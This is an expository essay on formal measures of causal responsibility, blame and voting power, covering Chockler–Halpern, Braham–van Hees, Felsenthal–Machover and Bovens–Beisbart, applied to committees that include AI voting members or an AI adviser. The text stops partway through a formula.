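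Unlike measures that divide a total of one among the voters, these degrees can add up to more than one. After a 3–2 vote, each of the three members in the majority has a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern accept that this can look odd. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although one of the 100 might reasonably protest that 99 others voted the same way. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

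The exact fractions are also less reliable than the ranking they produce. In his later article Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition", though he cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly this way. He suggests that 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> might sometimes be closer to people's intuitions, which would lower the figure for a 5–0 vote from 1/3 to 1/4. Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive measure gives 3/5 for the same vote. Under all three measures, a yes voter bears the most responsibility at 3–2 and the least at 5–0.

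### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows exactly what happened and how the outcome came about. People who act usually know less. To allow for this, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. If the agent considers a set *K* of situations possible, each consisting of a model and a context, and gives each a probability Pr, the degree of blame is

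Σ dr(*M*, *u*) Pr(*M*, *u*)

where the sum runs over the situations in *K*, and dr is the degree of responsibility that the act would have in each. For a committee member, the situations could be the different ways in which the others might vote.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, an example they credit to Tim Williamson. Only one rifle contains live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each of the ten thought there was one chance in ten that his rifle had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

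Mistaken beliefs can put a marksman's responsibility and blame at opposite extremes. If he has the live bullets but is certain that he has blanks, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0. These values are reversed if he is certain that he has the live bullets when somebody else does.

Degree of blame would be a poor basis for accountability if a careless agent could always plead ignorance. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, his degree of blame is 0 relative to his own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that the danger is well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs he should have had. Legal theories have also considered what an agent believes after the event. In this case, the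 patient's death makes it more likely that the drug was harmful.

### Whose beliefs count for an AI

The formula works with any set of beliefs, so somebody has to choose one. For an AI member, the main candidates are the system's own beliefs and the beliefs its deployer (the organisation that gave it the seat) should have had.

Before a vote, a language model can forecast how the others will vote and how likely the proposal is to cause harm. An organisation could save these forecasts, which would be more evidence than most human directors leave. But a stated forecast may not reflect what actually determined the model's vote. Even if it does, mistaken beliefs would excuse the AI. If it had assigned zero probability to the loan ruining the borrower, its degree of blame for the ruin would be 0, however obvious the risk was to everyone else.

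Using what the deployer should have known avoids that problem. If published tests had shown that the model overlooks a certain kind of risk, a lawyer could argue that the organisation ought to have read them, just as the doctor ought to have known about the drug. It is still awkward to combine one party's vote with another party's beliefs, since the organisation gave the AI its seat but did not itself vote for the loan.

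Structural equations can represent the decision to seat the AI as a separate act. Suppose the seat would otherwise have stayed empty and a proposal would still have needed three votes. If the AI votes yes, the decision to seat it has the same degree of responsibility as its vote, ranging from 1 if the proposal passes 3–2 down to 1/3 if it passes 5–0. If the organisation would otherwise have appointed a person who was certain to vote the same way, the decision to seat the AI made no difference to the result and has a degree of 0. This seems the fairer way to assess a deployer, because the assessment is based on the deployer's own act and what the deployer knew or should have known.

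Neither measure settles who is morally responsible. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives. By these definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done. An AI that backs a loan because every other option is worse gets the same degree of responsibility as one whose developer trained it to favour the borrower.

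The law may not accept partial responsibility either. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a 100-dollar bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could still recover the full 100 dollars from Suzy if Billy had no money.

### Votes of different weights

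Suppose everyone votes yes in the committee [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], where the two AI seats always vote alike. The pair's vote becomes critical if one person switches to no, because the other two people have only two votes between them. A person's vote becomes critical if the pair switches, for the same reason. Only one voter has to switch in each case, counting the pair as one, so the pair and each person all have a degree of 1/2. The pair has twice as many votes as each person, but the degree depends on how many voters would have to switch, not on their weights.

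The degrees also depend on how the analyst describes the seats. If the two AIs count as separate voters, this is an ordinary 5–0 vote and everybody has a degree of 1/3. If they count as one voter, each person's degree rises to 1/2, even though the people did nothing differently. *Joseph Y. Halpern: Actual Causality*, the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's review of Halpern's book, warns that judgements about causes in law and everyday life can vary with how people describe the events.

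Chockler and Halpern propose a weighted version for such cases. If wt(*X*) is the member's own weight and wt(*W*) is the smallest total weight that has to change, the degree is wt(*X*)/(wt(*W*) + wt(*X*)). Their illustration does not quite work. In it, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give both people a degree of 1/2 under the original measure, but removing either load would have saved the porch, so both should get 1, with or without weights. If the porch could bear less than 100 pounds, the original measure would give each person 1/2, and the weighted version would give 0.9 and 0.1.

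In his 2014 article Halpern discusses two further possibilities. One is to divide 1 by one plus the total weight that has to change, which leaves out the member's own weight. The other is to count how many of the possible changes to the other votes would make the member's vote critical. For a unanimous yes in the game [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | The AI pair | Each person |
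|---|---|---|
| Original degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted, including the member's own weight | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted, leaving out the member's own weight | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Share of possible changes that make the vote critical | 6/7 | 2/7 |

The last row is close to the Penrose–Banzhaf measures of 6/8 and 2/8 because this version counts nearly every way the others could have voted. Halpern had not worked out its consequences. Using it in a voting game would remove much of the reason to look at the votes actually cast. The two weighted versions still take those votes into account, but they give every critical voter a degree of 1. If members with eight and three votes together outvote a member with ten, the first two each get 1, which Halpern thinks many people would find reasonable.

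### Halpern's 2015 revision

To show that the AI's vote mattered in a 5–0 decision, the original definition imagines that C and D voted no, when in fact they voted yes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, no longer allows this. The analyst may hold other variables at their actual values but may not give them new ones. AC2 now requires only that, for some set *W* with actual values *w*,

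(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*

No single vote in a 5–0 decision meets this condition. Any three votes together do, because the proposal would have failed if all three had been different but would still have passed if only two had been. Those three votes therefore form a joint cause, and each of the five votes is *part of a cause*. In an 11–0 election, a joint cause consists of six votes.

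One advantage of the revision is its handling of an example from Livengood, in which A wins an election against B by 17–2. Under the older definitions, the 17 votes for A are causes of the victory and the two votes for B are not. But if there is a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes, the two votes for B become causes of A's victory too, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to C, one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by switching to C as well. Similarly, the older definitions could make an AI partly responsible for the selection of a software supplier it opposed, merely because there was a third bidder. Under the revision, the votes for B are not causes.

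The revision hardly changes the numbers for committees. Alechina and colleagues use a matching degree of responsibility, 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of variables in the joint cause plus the number held fixed. The analyst chooses the joint cause that makes *k* smallest. This again gives 1/3 for a 5–0 vote and 1/6 for 11–0. The problem with weights also remains, because the AI pair and one person form a joint cause of two voters and so get 1/2 each. Halpern has suggested reading "part of a cause" as "cause". On that reading, *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds that the revision disagrees with its immediate predecessor in only three of Halpern's examples, including the 17–2 election.

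A part of a cause can also become a cause in its own right if the model describes the outcome in more detail. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that either a match or lightning could have started alone, but that burned more intensely because of both. If the intensity matters enough to include in the model, the match and the lightning are each causes. Likewise, if a regulator let the loan through only because the committee had approved it 5–0, each of the five votes was critical.

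### Agents that act more than once

Besides casting a vote, an AI member may negotiate, respond to what others do and bring a rejected proposal back at the next meeting. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the measure to agents that act repeatedly with incomplete information. It begins with a version in which an agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value of *m*/*k* across all causes, where *m* is the number of the agent's acts in a cause and *k* is the total number of acts in that cause and in the circumstances assumed along with it.

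Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this version gives an agent a lower degree of responsibility for having a back-up plan. An assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had not already been poisoned. The victim would have survived only if the assassin had refrained both times, so *k* is 2 and the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin without a back-up plan would have a degree of 1 for the same murder. By the same logic, an AI that would have resubmitted a harmful proposal until it passed could seem less responsible than one that would have given up.

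Their solution is to leave the agent's own assumed acts out of *k*, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also take account of every cause in which the agent took part, instead of only the one that gives the highest value:

Σ *b<sub>c</sub>* (*m<sub>c</sub>*/*k<sub>c</sub>*) / Σ *b<sub>c</sub>*

The sums run over the causes *c*, each paired with the changes that show it is a cause. The analyst chooses the weights *b<sub>c</sub>*.

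Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause to allow for agents that respond to one another. In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under Halpern's revision, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The new definition excludes the bodyguard's choice, since changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the victim. It also counts an act as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing in the imagined case as in the real one.

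The researchers compared the definitions in simulations of a team version of Goofspiel, a card game, using 50 games for each of five deck sizes. When the two players on a team made 12 moves between them, Halpern's revision misclassified at least two of the moves in at least half of the games, judged by whether the players would have had the same information. Correcting such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. Because the researchers proposed this standard themselves, the results are stronger evidence that the choice of definition matters than that their definition is the right one.

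Extending the measure to real organisations would be hard. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility is in general harder than any problem in the class NP, on standard assumptions. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes the full computation as intractable for all but very small systems. A single vote among equal members needs only the short formula above, but for the card games Triantafyllou and colleagues had to search through the players' alternative moves. They also assumed they knew exactly how each player would respond in every situation. An organisation could perhaps test its AI members thoroughly enough to know this, but it could not do the same for its human members.

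## Shares of causation: applying a power index to the votes actually cast

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, so an organisation cannot use them to calculate what fraction of a decision came from its AI. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) proposes a measure that does give this fraction, by applying the counting method of a power index to a vote that has already happened. A power index counts every winning coalition in which a member's vote would be critical, while this measure counts only those coalitions whose members all voted yes.

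### The NESS test

The measure starts from the NESS test, which legal theorists developed for cases in which the but-for test fails. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions for the outcome. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the legal scholar Richard Wright later gave it the form that Braham and van Hees use.

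In their example, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people could lift it, but all three do. No walker's help is necessary, because the other two could manage without it, and no walker could lift the trunk alone. But any two walkers are enough, and each pair needs both its members to lift the trunk. Every walker belongs to two such pairs, so all three help to cause the rescue. A 3–0 vote under majority rule has the same structure.

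A committee member's yes vote passes the test if it is critical in some winning coalition of members who actually voted yes. After a 5–0 vote in the committee of four people and an AI, the AI's vote passes because A, B and the AI were enough to approve the proposal, but A and B alone were not.

The weak version of the test requires only that the act itself be necessary to the set, while the strong version requires every element of the set to be necessary. The strong version therefore excludes superfluous elements, such as a child who picks up twigs while the others lift the trunk. In a voting game, both versions identify the same votes as causes, because one can drop the superfluous votes from any winning coalition until only necessary ones remain, but the number of sets can differ between them.

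Either version can give no share of causation to a member who voted for a harmful proposal. Suppose five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The two largest members and one small member vote yes. The two largest have 55 votes together, and neither could have passed the proposal with only the small member's 15 added, so the small member's vote was not a cause. If another small member had also voted yes, the first small member's vote would have been a cause, because the largest member and the two small ones have 65 votes together.

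Braham and van Hees think the small member could still deserve blame if the harm was foreseeable, since only the way the others voted kept its vote from being a cause. If the small member were an AI that had backed a ruinous loan, its share of causation would be zero, but the organisation would still have good reason to retrain it.

### Two ways of counting

Braham and van Hees illustrate the choice between the two versions with a committee of five. Voter 1 can pass a proposal alone, and any three of the other four can pass one together. A company might have such a rule if it let an AI approve payments by itself but required three of its four managers to approve a payment when the AI did not. Suppose all five vote yes.

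| | Voter 1 | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal winning coalitions that include the voter | 1 | 3 |
| Share of all such memberships | 1/13 | 3/13 |
| Winning coalitions in which the voter is critical | 11 | 3 |
| Share of all such memberships | 11/23 | 3/23 |

The top two rows use the strong test. The minimal winning coalitions are voter 1 alone and the four possible trios of the other voters. Voter 1 belongs to one of these coalitions and each of the others belongs to three, which makes 13 memberships in all. Voter 1 gets the smallest share, 1/13, because it can win alone and so belongs to no larger minimal winning coalition.

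The bottom two rows use the weak test. Voter 1 is critical when it votes yes alone, with any one of the others (four ways) or with any two of them (six ways). Each of the others is critical only in the three trios that include that voter and exclude voter 1. In general, if *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of coalitions of actual yes voters in which member *i* is critical, the member's share is

*β<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *c<sub>j</sub>*

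where the sum runs over all the members.

Braham and van Hees prefer this second count because voter 1 can do alone anything the others can do. One objection is that it includes coalitions with idle members, such as voters 1, 2 and 3, where voter 1 would have been enough. They reply that lifting a trunk while a child picks up twigs is a different event from lifting it while she does not, even if the twigs make no difference. That is a rather weak reason for including such coalitions, but a method that gives voter 1 a third of each other voter's share is surely worse. Chockler and Halpern's measure does not give voter 1 a larger share either. Each of the five voters gets 1/3, because two other votes would have to change before that voter became critical.

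The strong count corresponds to a power index that the economist Manfred Holler introduced in 1982, and the weak count corresponds to the normalised Banzhaf index. After a unanimous vote, a member's share is its normalised Banzhaf index. After a divided vote, it is the index the member would have if the yes voters alone formed the committee and the quota stayed the same.

When everyone has one vote, this share is 1 divided by the number of yes voters. The AI gets 1/3 after a 3–2 vote, 1/4 after 4–1 and 1/5 after 5–0. The quota doesn't affect the share, so after a 5–0 vote the AI gets 1/5 even if the rule required unanimity and the AI could have stopped the proposal by itself.

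### Responsibility as an absolute amount

In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility*, Felsenthal and Machover (2008) accept the NESS test but object to dividing up a fixed total. They compare two committees of three in which everyone votes yes, one deciding by majority and the other by unanimity. Braham and van Hees's index gives each voter 1/3 in both. Felsenthal and Machover consider the voters under unanimity clearly more responsible, because any one of them could have prevented the outcome.

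They suggest measuring responsibility by Coleman's power to prevent action, calculated among the members who actually voted yes. If *S* is the set of yes voters, member *i*'s responsibility is

*γ<sub>i</sub>* = *η<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) / *ω*(*S*)

where *ω*(*S*) is the number of winning coalitions that can be formed from members of *S*, and *η<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) is the number of these in which *i* is critical. Anyone who voted no gets 0.

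Suppose A, B, C and the AI outvote D by four to one. The yes voters can form five winning coalitions: all four together, and four trios. The AI is critical in the three trios that include it, so its responsibility is 3/5. After a 3–2 vote there is only one winning coalition and the AI is critical in it, so its responsibility is 1. After a 5–0 vote its responsibility is 3/8, the same as its power to prevent action under the rule. In the committees of three, each voter gets 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity.

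The calculation leaves out the no voters even though it imagines some yes voters voting no, which may look arbitrary. Felsenthal and Machover compare the problem with a poisoning. If a man dies after eating poisoned mushrooms and drinking harmless wine, the wine did not help to kill him, even though it would have if it had also been poisoned. Treating a no voter as a possible yes voter makes a similar mistake if voting no just means leaving things as they are, but the comparison is weaker if voting no is as much an act as voting yes.

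Their stronger argument is that a member whose vote was critical should never be less responsible than one whose vote was not. Counting coalitions from the whole committee can violate this condition. It would also give the AI 3/8 for every proposal it helped to pass, whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0, discarding most of the information in the votes.

The measure still treats all winning coalitions of yes voters as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover call their approach "largely aprioristic" and offer the result as a benchmark for cases where only the voting rule and the votes are known. If investigators knew that A and B always voted together, they would have reason to exclude coalitions that include only one of them.

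### The takeover paradox

Felsenthal and Machover also show that a voter can reduce its share of causation by acquiring more votes. In one committee of seven, the members have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 11 to pass. If everyone votes yes, the largest voter's share on Braham and van Hees's index is 11/23, or about 47.8%.

Now suppose the largest voter buys one small member's vote, and everyone again votes yes. The game becomes [11; 7, 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1], and the largest voter's share falls to 17/36, or about 47.2%. It seems to have done less to cause the same outcome, even though it cast more votes for it.

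The absolute measure shows where the change comes from:

| Member | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voter | 1 | 1 |
| Voter with five votes | 31/33 | 15/17 |
| Voter who sold the vote | 1/33 | 0 |
| Each other small voter | 1/33 | 1/17 |
| Total | 69/33 | 36/17 |

The largest voter has a veto both times, so its responsibility stays at 1. The remaining small voters matter more than before, because the largest voter now needs only four of them, instead of five, to pass a proposal. Total responsibility rises from about 2.09 to 2.12, so the largest voter's share of it falls slightly.

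Felsenthal and Machover accept that an authority may need relative shares to divide a fixed reward or penalty, but they think it should derive the shares from the absolute amounts and expect some odd results.

### The measures side by side

The table below compares the three measures for the committee of four people and an AI, except in the last two rows, which are for the committee [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], where the two AI seats always vote alike.

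| Vote and member | Chockler–Halpern | Felsenthal–Machover | Braham–van Hees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2, each yes voter | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4–1, each yes voter | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| 5–0, each yes voter | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/5 |
| Unanimous, the AI pair | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Unanimous, each person beside the pair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure and Felsenthal and Machover's agree that a critical vote has full responsibility, but differ in how quickly responsibility falls as the majority grows. Chockler and Halpern look only for the smallest change that would make a vote critical, while Felsenthal and Machover count all the coalitions in which the vote would be critical. In an 11–0 vote decided by simple majority, the figures are 0.17 and 0.25 respectively. The scores that Abizadeh and Vetta use in their recursive measure fall more slowly, to 0.55 for the same vote.

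The measures differ more sharply on the two AI seats. Counting these seats as one voter raises each person's responsibility for a unanimous decision on Chockler and Halpern's measure but lowers it from 3/8 to 1/4 on Felsenthal and Machover's. An organisation could therefore make its human members seem either more or less responsible by its choice of measure.

### One act or several

Braham and van Hees refine the index to avoid some of these difficulties. They consider three firms that each dump a different toxin into a river, where any one of the toxins would have killed all the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If the first firm then takes over the third and dumps both toxins, the simple index gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the river contains the same toxins as before. In the refined index, Braham and van Hees count each dumping as a separate act, calculate each act's share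 and add up the shares for each firm. The first firm gets 2/3 and the other 1/3.

The refined index treats the two AI seats' votes as two acts and gives the pair 2/5. Each person gets 1/5, the same as if the seats had voted independently. The refinement also removes the takeover paradox. If the largest voter's original six votes are one act and the vote it bought is another, its share rises from 33/69 to 34/69.

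Whether the AI pair performed one act or two seems to depend on how the system works. If the model runs once and the software enters its answer for both seats, it is hard to see two acts. If the model considers the proposal separately for each seat and could have reached different answers, counting two acts is more reasonable.

The refinement has a drawback when members have large blocks of votes. Braham and van Hees divide acts that differ only in quantity into equal units. If one firm dumps two litres of a toxin, another dumps half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish, they count five acts of half a litre each. The second firm gets a share of 1/5, even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by dumping nothing. They accept this result because they do not think that being unable to prevent a harm excuses someone who contributed to it.

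If every vote in a committee is a unit, however, each member's share of a unanimous decision is its share of the votes. Luxembourg would have had 1/17 of the responsibility for unanimous decisions in the early European Economic Community, where its vote could never change the result. Halpern considers a more extreme case, in which one voter has 1,000 votes and another has one. Counting units would give the small voter 1/1001 of the responsibility for a unanimous result. But if the large voter can split its votes, the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the large voter could have divided its votes evenly and left the single vote to decide.

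### Whether a larger majority reduces responsibility

All the measures in the table give the AI less responsibility for a 5–0 decision than for a 3–2 decision. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, think this is a mistake. If two companies each dump enough poison into a river to kill the fish, a third company that does the same should not make the first two less responsible. They quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's complaint that wrongdoers would otherwise only have to "invite a few more friends to participate" to reduce their responsibility.

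Chockler and Halpern rely on the intuition that voters are less responsible for an 11–0 result than for a 6–5 result. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs attribute this intuition to the pressure to conform. When everybody behaves badly, it is harder for any one person to behave well, and that may be a partial excuse. On their account, the number of redundant causes does not matter in itself. This excuse would not apply to an AI that voted before seeing anyone else's vote, or to one that felt no such pressure.

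They recommend measuring how close an act came to being *sufficient* for the outcome, rather than how close it came to being *necessary*. If it takes ten units of poison to kill the fish, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one, both acts were necessary, but the first was much closer to being sufficient. By this measure, the AI's vote would presumably count equally at 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0, since in each case it supplied one of the three votes needed.

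The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between rules. Suppose all five members vote yes, first under a rule that requires unanimity and then under a permissive rule that lets any single member approve a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives the AI 1 under unanimity, where its vote was necessary, and 1/31 under the permissive rule, where any of the other four yes votes would have been enough. A measure of closeness to sufficiency would score the AI higher under the permissive rule, where its vote was sufficient by itself, than under unanimity, where it needed the other four. Braham and van Hees's index gives 1/5 in both cases.

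### Does causation come in degrees?

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio used a similar conflict, with shooters in place of voters, to argue that degrees of causation are an illusion. Demirtas (2022) replies in *Causation comes in degrees* that philosophers do not usually conclude that something is an illusion because two theories of it disagree. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but few people infer that no action is right.

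Demirtas also answers the objection that causation can't come in degrees because an act either is a cause or is not. A belief also either is justified or is not, yet one belief can be better justified than another. Two causes need not be equal just because both were necessary. If a tank needs ten gallons of water and Suzy pours in seven while Timmy pours in three, it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

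The argument for degrees of causation is that many practices would be hard to explain without them. Historians ask whether nationalism did more than militarism to cause the First World War, and courts ask which of two factories did more to pollute a river. Demirtas accepts that each practice might have some other explanation, but thinks a single notion of graded causation explains them all more simply.

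Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that there is a single notion of causal contribution. They imagine that one of the five co-authors had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another spent the most hours on routine tasks, and a third wrote most of the words. Anyone who asks which of them contributed most has to say whether they mean ideas, time or words, and "more causing" would not be a helpful answer. The same question arises when somebody thinks of a proposal, an AI drafts it and a committee approves it.

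They mainly argue that judgements about responsibility don't need degrees of causation. Suppose an investigator says that the AI was more of a cause of a 3–2 decision than of a 5–0 decision, because its vote was critical only in the 3–2 case. The fact that the vote was critical can support a judgement about responsibility directly, without first being converted into a degree of causation. They grant that someone could try the same argument against causation itself. But they think degrees are different, because several graded features matter for different purposes, and calling one of them "the degree of causation" wrongly suggests that it matters most.

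Could the features be combined into an overall ranking of causes? Baron and colleagues argue that they could not, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining voters' preferences. They want the overall ranking to meet four conditions:

- It should work for any pattern of rankings on the separate features.
- If one cause ranks above another on every feature, it should rank above it overall.
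- The order of two causes should not depend on how a third one ranks.
- No single feature should always settle the result.

Arrow showed that no method can satisfy all four conditions when there are at least three things to rank. But his theorem applies to methods that use only the order in which each feature ranks the causes. The measures for committees produce numbers, so an analyst could take a weighted average of them without breaking any of the conditions. Someone would still have to choose the weights, because the votes don't determine them. The theorem therefore seems less damaging than the simpler point about the co-authors.

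The two sides disagree less about committees than it may appear, because Baron and colleagues accept that the underlying graded facts are real. In a 5–0 vote, the AI supplied one of the three votes needed, two other members would have had to switch before its vote became critical, and it was critical in six of the 16 winning coalitions. An organisation can report any of these facts as long as it specifies which one it means. Saying only that the AI was "20% responsible" does not specify this, and 33% or 37.5% would have been just as defensible.

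An AI's share can also be a share of the harm. In one of Baron and colleagues' examples, one director's actions cost a company a million dollars and another's cost it a hundred thousand before it went bankrupt. The first director caused more of the loss, whether or not causation comes in degrees. Some committee decisions can be divided in this way, though a vote to approve or reject a fixed loan cannot. Suppose a committee lends the average of the amounts its members propose. If four people propose $80,000 each and the AI proposes $180,000, the loan is $100,000, which is $20,000 more than it would have been without the AI.

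Negligence also comes in degrees. If the director who lost a hundred thousand dollars had taken out unauthorised loans, while the other had only been a little careless, the first could be more liable despite causing the smaller loss. Similarly, an organisation that gave an AI a vote without testing it could be seriously at fault even if the AI cast only one of five yes votes.

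## Advice: influence that works through other members' votes

Aiden Insight, the AI observer at International Holding Company, has no vote, so its formal voting power is zero on both the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index. But if most directors follow its recommendations, it could settle more decisions than any single director. An organisation that takes away an AI's vote but still shows its recommendations to the members may therefore reduce its influence very little.

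An AI with a vote raises the same problem if other members would have followed it to the other side.

### Letting the other votes respond

In *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (2011), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Claus Beisbart measure a member's voting power, including their influence through other members' votes. They switch the member's vote, let every vote that depends on it respond, and calculate how much the chance of passing the proposal changes. They prove that the result equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure when members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

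An earlier version, *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008), includes an example with three judges, A, B and C, who decide by majority. Each votes yes half the time. B follows A's lead and votes the same way 90% of the time, while C votes independently.

If A votes yes, the proposal fails only if B votes against A and C also votes no, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If A votes no, the proposal passes only if B and C both vote yes, which also has a probability of 0.05. Switching A's vote from no to yes raises the chance of passing from 0.05 to 0.95, and A's power is the difference, 0.9.

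B's vote predicts the outcome just as well as A's, since the proposal passes 95% of the time when B votes yes and 5% of the time when B votes no. But B has no influence over A. If B voted no and somebody switched that vote to yes, A would probably still vote no, and the chance of passing would rise only from 5% to 55%. B's power is therefore 0.5. C can change the result only when A and B disagree, so C's power is 0.1. The standard measure gives all three members a power of 0.5.

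The general formula averages over the two ways a member might have voted:

*D<sub>i</sub>* = *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0</sup> P(*i* votes no) + *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1</sup> P(*i* votes yes)

Here *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is how much the chance of passing would rise if member *i* switched from no to yes, and *D<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1</sup> is how much it would fall if *i* switched from yes to no. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to find the average effect of a treatment.

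The value can be negative. If B and C always voted against A, A's power would be −1, because A could get a proposal passed only by opposing it. If colleagues distrusted an AI this much, it would still strongly influence the outcome, but in the opposite direction to its votes.

In the workshop draft *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) propose a variant, the *causal influence measure*, which is the probability that the outcome would differ if the member acted differently. It is never negative, and it equals *D* unless switching a vote can push the outcome the opposite way.

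The draft also deals with a gap in the evidence. Knowing that B votes as A does 90% of the time does not reveal how B would respond to A on a particular proposal. Let *κ* be the probability that B copies A. To produce the 90% match, the probabilities must be:

| B's response to A | Probability | Chance that switching A's vote switches the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the same way | *κ* | 1 |
| Votes the opposite way | *κ* − 0.8 | 0 |
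| Votes yes regardless | 0.9 − *κ* | 1/2 |
| Votes no regardless | 0.9 − *κ* | 1/2 |

In the second row, A and B always cancel each other out, so C decides. The total is *κ* + (0.9 − *κ*)/2 + (0.9 − *κ*)/2, which is 0.9 for every value of *κ*. The draft misprints the probability in the second row as 1.8 − 2*κ*, but this doesn't change the result because that row adds nothing to the total.

The same method works for a vote that has already happened. Suppose all three voted no. No single vote was critical, but B was either copying A or voting no regardless. The probability that B was copying is *κ*/0.9, and *κ* is at least 0.8, so there is at least an 8/9 chance that the proposal would have passed if A had supported it. This time that probability depends on *κ*, which nobody can work out from the voting record.

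### Influence and shared views

Votes can also match because members think alike. If A and B agree 90% of the time only because they share political views, switching A's vote would leave B's unchanged, and A loses the extra power:

| Member | Standard measure | B follows A | A and B share views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The voting records would look the same in the last two columns. C has little power in both, because C rarely gets to break a tie.

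In the earlier hypothetical committee of three people and two AI seats, the AI seats run the same model and always vote alike. If one seat copies the other, the leading seat has a power of 0.75 and the copying seat 0.375. If the two seats reach the same answer separately, each has a power of only 0.375, because switching one seat's vote would not change the other's. But a developer who changed the model would change both votes, so the model has a power of 0.75 in either case. An AI's measured power can therefore depend on whether the analyst is assessing a seat or the model behind it.

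Calculating how often each member's vote is critical in practice would miss this kind of influence. Machover's note *Discussion topic* (2007) gives an example in which five members decide by majority and every decision splits 5–0 or 4–1. No member's vote is ever critical, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody has any influence. Bovens and Beisbart suppose that the members vote in turn and each is influenced by everyone who has already voted. On their assumptions, the first member has a power of 2/3, the next three have 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the last has none.

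Bovens and Beisbart argue that an opinion leader's influence over colleagues can work through the vote itself, because members often sway others by voting first, or by letting it be known how they will vote. This is their reply to a defender of the standard measure who might object that such influence has nothing to do with the vote. Their measure still depends on the voting rule. If one member has three of the five votes, that member's power is 1, and the others have none unless they can sway that member's vote. An organisation can avoid the dispute by reporting both figures, because the standard measure describes the rule it chose and the causal one describes how members behave under that rule.

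### An adviser without a vote

Suppose an AI advises three people who decide by majority. In this hypothetical committee, each person independently follows the advice with probability 1/2 and otherwise flips a coin. To find the AI's influence, reverse its advice and keep everything else the same, including who follows it and how the coins land:

| People who follow the advice | Probability | Chance that reversing the advice reverses the outcome |
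|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 |

A single follower decides the outcome only if the other two people split. Across all cases, reversing the advice reverses the outcome with probability 11/16, or about 0.69.

Each person's vote is critical when the other two disagree. Each of them votes in line with the advice three-quarters of the time, so they disagree with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Without the AI, this probability would be 1/2. The AI has nearly twice as much influence as any voter, even though it has no vote itself.

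If *r* is the probability that each person follows the advice, the AI's influence is (3*r* − *r*³)/2 and each person's vote is critical with probability (1 − *r*²)/2:

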